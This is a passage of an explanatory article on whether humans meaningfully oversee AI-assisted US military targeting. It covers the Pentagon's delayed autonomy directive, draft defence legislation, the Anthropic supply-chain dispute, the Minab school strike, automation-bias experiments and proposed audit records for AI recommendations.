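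The deadline passed three months ago, and no revised directive is publicly available. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers may know more than the public. The department is also preparing to field many more of the weapons the directive governs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons is due to start work by October 2027.

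The military has also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that staffs follow when they choose targets. Bloomberg reported on the internal document in June, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). A Chinese-language summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), reports that humans initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Russian media have an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, so the exact wording deserves some caution. If the summary is right, current doctrine is closer to Plumb's promise than the directive is, since it covers the staff who choose targets as well as the weapons. But Plumb said "always", and the doctrine already allows for the possibility that AI will initiate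 actions instead.

Congress may settle part of the question. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June that would:

- write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, without saying how much is appropriate;
- require autonomous weapons to allow for supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets;
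- set up a register of failures and near misses;
- forbid AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes human judgment. This rule would apply to the tools Plumb was talking about.

The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying which commander or operator is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Neither text would require a person to approve every shot. The Phalanx could keep working as it does now, and the Senate's rules would make its kind of supervision roughly the legal minimum. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according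 to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### Limits agreed with AI companies

The AI companies' usage policies were public when Plumb claimed there were clear limits with them. Anthropic's policy prohibited using its models to produce or modify "systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". All Global News, which carried a reworded version of the interview, noted that even early planning for a strike seemed to conflict with several developers' policies. The use she recommended was therefore hard to reconcile with the published limits, unless the companies had privately agreed to looser terms.

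A year later, the largest of these relationships broke down over this point. According to the Congressional Research Service, Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it was using the model. Officials worried that the company might try to block uses it disliked. The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy, but not to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

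No statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive lets officials approve them, so the phrase "all lawful purposes" is very broad. Anthropic's exception would therefore have ruled out something the Pentagon's own rules allow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's models were not reliable enough to run them. Plumb had also given reliability as one of her two reasons for answering "No".

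The Pentagon has a reasonable case too. Unlike a supplier, it answers to elected leaders and the courts for how it fights. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object halfway through. The Pentagon's refusal to accept the exception doesn't prove that it meant to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, and no public evidence shows that it has put any leading model in one. Still, if Plumb's "always" had been settled policy, the department would have given up very little by accepting a written ban on fully autonomous weapons.

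On 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, with up to six months to phase out its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

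Plumb may have reached clear understandings with the companies in unpublished contracts. If so, those understandings broke down in her successors' first serious disagreement with a supplier. The June memorandum makes another such disagreement riskier for a company because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Pentagon must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

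## Is human approval a real check at this speed?

Human approval is a real check only if the person giving it can discover that a recommendation is wrong and has time to respond. The public does not know how often American officers could do both in the Iran war. Experiments suggest that people defer to a machine's advice too easily, but people have also planned terrible strikes without AI.

Plumb described people and software working together throughout the process, and she rejected the idea that "humans just check a box."

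In the missile launcher case, an officer following her model would ask how often the launcher has visited the village, doubt the answer, send the drone back for another look and turn down the first plan because of the houses nearby. Each step is a chance to catch a mistake. In the version she rejected, which also has a human in the loop, the same officer would see a target, a confidence score and an approval button, with another target next in the queue.

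### The case against relying on the reviewer

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organization AI Now Institute, has led safety audits of AI systems. She argues that people who double-check a model's work are unlikely to catch every mistake, because the model may draw on thousands of data points, far more than a reviewer could sift through. "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she says. She is particularly worried about sentiment analysis, in which software judges people's attitudes from what they write, because even humans find those attitudes hard to assess.

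A reviewer doesn't always have to retrace the model's steps, though. If the software reports a launcher in a yard, an officer can look at fresh video of the yard. Khlaaf's argument is strongest when no such quick check is possible, for example when software concludes from phone calls and social media posts that a man belongs to an armed group. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review such a case. The analyst does not speak the local dialect and the translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust an automated translation. With so little time, the analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms what the software suggested.

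Language models also make the reviewer's job harder because their mistakes are well written. Kane and Chaudhry warn that reviewers may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They cite a test called HalluLens, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025 and made models answer from memory, so it is a poor guide to errors in Maven, where the model reads reports that staff have supplied. But Just Security notes that generative AI sometimes invents citations too, and a reviewer can discover this only by looking for the cited report.

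An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's model, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The article also mentions reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved the recommendations of an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. Those reports relied on unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputes them, saying that its systems help human analysts and do not replace them.

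### How much time did reviewers have in Iran?

The 2,000 targets in 96 hours from Stanley's declaration work out at about 21 an hour, or one every 2.9 minutes. That is the average gap between targets. An officer could have had longer to consider each one, because several teams can review different targets at once. The team numbers below are illustrative, since the Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people did this work.

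| Teams working in parallel (illustrative) | Time per target, 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Time per target, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

These figures assume that the teams worked around the clock and that every review took place after the war began. The second assumption is probably false, since the opening target list was most likely ready beforehand. The time needed for a review also depends on the target. Twenty-nine minutes may be plenty for a radar station that has stood on the same hill for ten years, but far too little for a flat where a commander is thought to be sleeping. The rate alone cannot show whether the reviews were adequate.

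If a proper review takes an hour, about 21 teams have to be reviewing targets at any moment to keep up. Maven's best-known exercise result, however, was that about 20 people could do the work of 2,000. If those 20 worked in two twelve-hour shifts and each reviewed targets alone, they would have 29 minutes per target and no time for anything else.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much,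 and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Many of the 1.2 million people who have used the Pentagon's chatbot portal are probably in the group that knows a little.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance.

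Both experiments tested ordinary people, not trained targeting staff. Holbrook's participants also had only a fleeting memory of the image, so it was reasonable for them to consider a second opinion. They could not ask for another picture, as an intelligence officer often can, but an officer may be ten hours into a shift with a long queue of targets. Neither experiment tested a language model that can argue for its answer, so the effect of fluent writing could be larger or smaller than these results suggest.

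*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommends clear limits on what each system is for, thorough training for its operators, and continuing work to reduce risks such as biased data and automation bias. A tool that works well on radar sites in open desert, for instance, should be tested again before it is used on apartment blocks. These conditions are hard to meet under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which according to Kane and Chaudhry requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Operators would barely have learned one model's weaknesses before the next arrived. As well as too much trust, Kane and Chaudhry see a danger that operators who do not know when a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it.

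### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran's ambassador said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026). A later count gives 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school and that the missile was a Tomahawk. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next to the school, whose building had once been part of that base. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), the Oman Observer's version of the article, reports that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

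The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people, including some who knew about the role of AI in the Iran operations, and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. These findings trace the mistake to old data and to coordinates that officers created, not to AI, but they do not rule out that AI played a part. Central Command was using Maven at the time, and it is not publicly known whether the old record passed through that system, whether a language model summarized or ranked the target, or what the last person to approve the strike had seen.

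The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report of warnings before the strike. If that is right, the people who could have stopped the missile either did not receive the warnings or were not persuaded by them. The investigation was still open then. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) had reported in March that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

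The pace of the war may have had little to do with the mistake. If the school was on a target list drawn up before the war, planners had much longer than 2.9 minutes to check it. But extra time helps little if every reviewer consults the same old record. One recent photograph of the building might have been enough to catch the error. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. OPB adds that Hegseth had drastically cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians.

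### Mistakes without AI

Targeting staff made mistakes like this long before language models. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed this one at its old address. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and had hours of live video, but they still mistook him for a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general partly blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

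The former commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose therefore have a serious reply to the critics. One of the reports that Joseph Votel's staff had no time to read could have mentioned a school. Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through much more data. David Deptula, the main attack planner for the coalition's 1991 air campaign against Iraq, accepts AI that supports the kill chain and objects only to AI that controls it. He cares whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

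Faster analysis can also leave more time for that judgment. Suppose the launcher will leave the village in four hours and reading the reports on it takes three, leaving the officer one hour to decide. If a language model reads the reports in ten minutes, the officer has almost four hours, enough to check the model's main claims against the reports and wait for new video.

This is the best argument for Plumb's position, but it depends on staff spending the saved hours on the same launcher. A commander with 400 other targets waiting will be tempted to use that time on them instead. Deptula's distinction between support and control also becomes unclear if reviewers accept nearly everything the software recommends, since the software is then choosing the targets in practice.

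### The September hearing and other proposals

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

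- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Two of the organizations had set out their positions in June. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain. That would remove the risk of automation bias, but it would also remove the help Votel wanted, and it would not have updated the old record on Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) restated the group's long-standing concern about the loss of "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

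Others would keep the technology and regulate the approval. A bipartisan House bill introduced on 17 July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). The "or" could allow general oversight alone, which is much less than approval of each strike. The article argues that control can't be reduced to "who clicks last".

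Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group accepted that autonomy has military value but warned that trained software behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. This unpredictability matters more as proposals extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground combat and cities. A legal duty to have a person approve each strike would still not help if that person could not find out that a building on an old base is now a school.

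### Records that would settle the question

The Cove's article suggests that units keep a record of every strike that began with an AI recommendation, naming the model, its confidence score, the evidence that staff checked and any doubts about the data. It would also have the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Records that could decide between Plumb and her critics would need a little more:

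- when the recommendation appeared, when someone approved it, and how many others that person handled in the same hour;
- which evidence the reviewer opened, and whether any of it came from a source the software had not used;
- how often reviewers rejected or changed a recommendation, and why;
- how many strikes later proved mistaken, with and without AI, for similar kinds of target.

Plumb's account would look right if reviewers spent longer on the difficult cases, often changed the software's plans, and made fewer mistakes than staffs working without it. The critics would be right if approvals took a few seconds whatever the target, and nobody had opened the evidence before approving the mistaken ones. Maven's logs may already contain much of this information. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges lawmakers to question defence officials about AI in targeting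 and the safeguards for civilians. Lawmakers could ask for these figures, in a classified session if necessary.

A low rejection rate would prove little by itself, because both excellent software and careless reviewers produce one. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners notice. The Pentagon could test its reviewers the same way in exercises, by adding a few schools and fuel lorries to the list of recommended targets and counting how many the reviewers approve.
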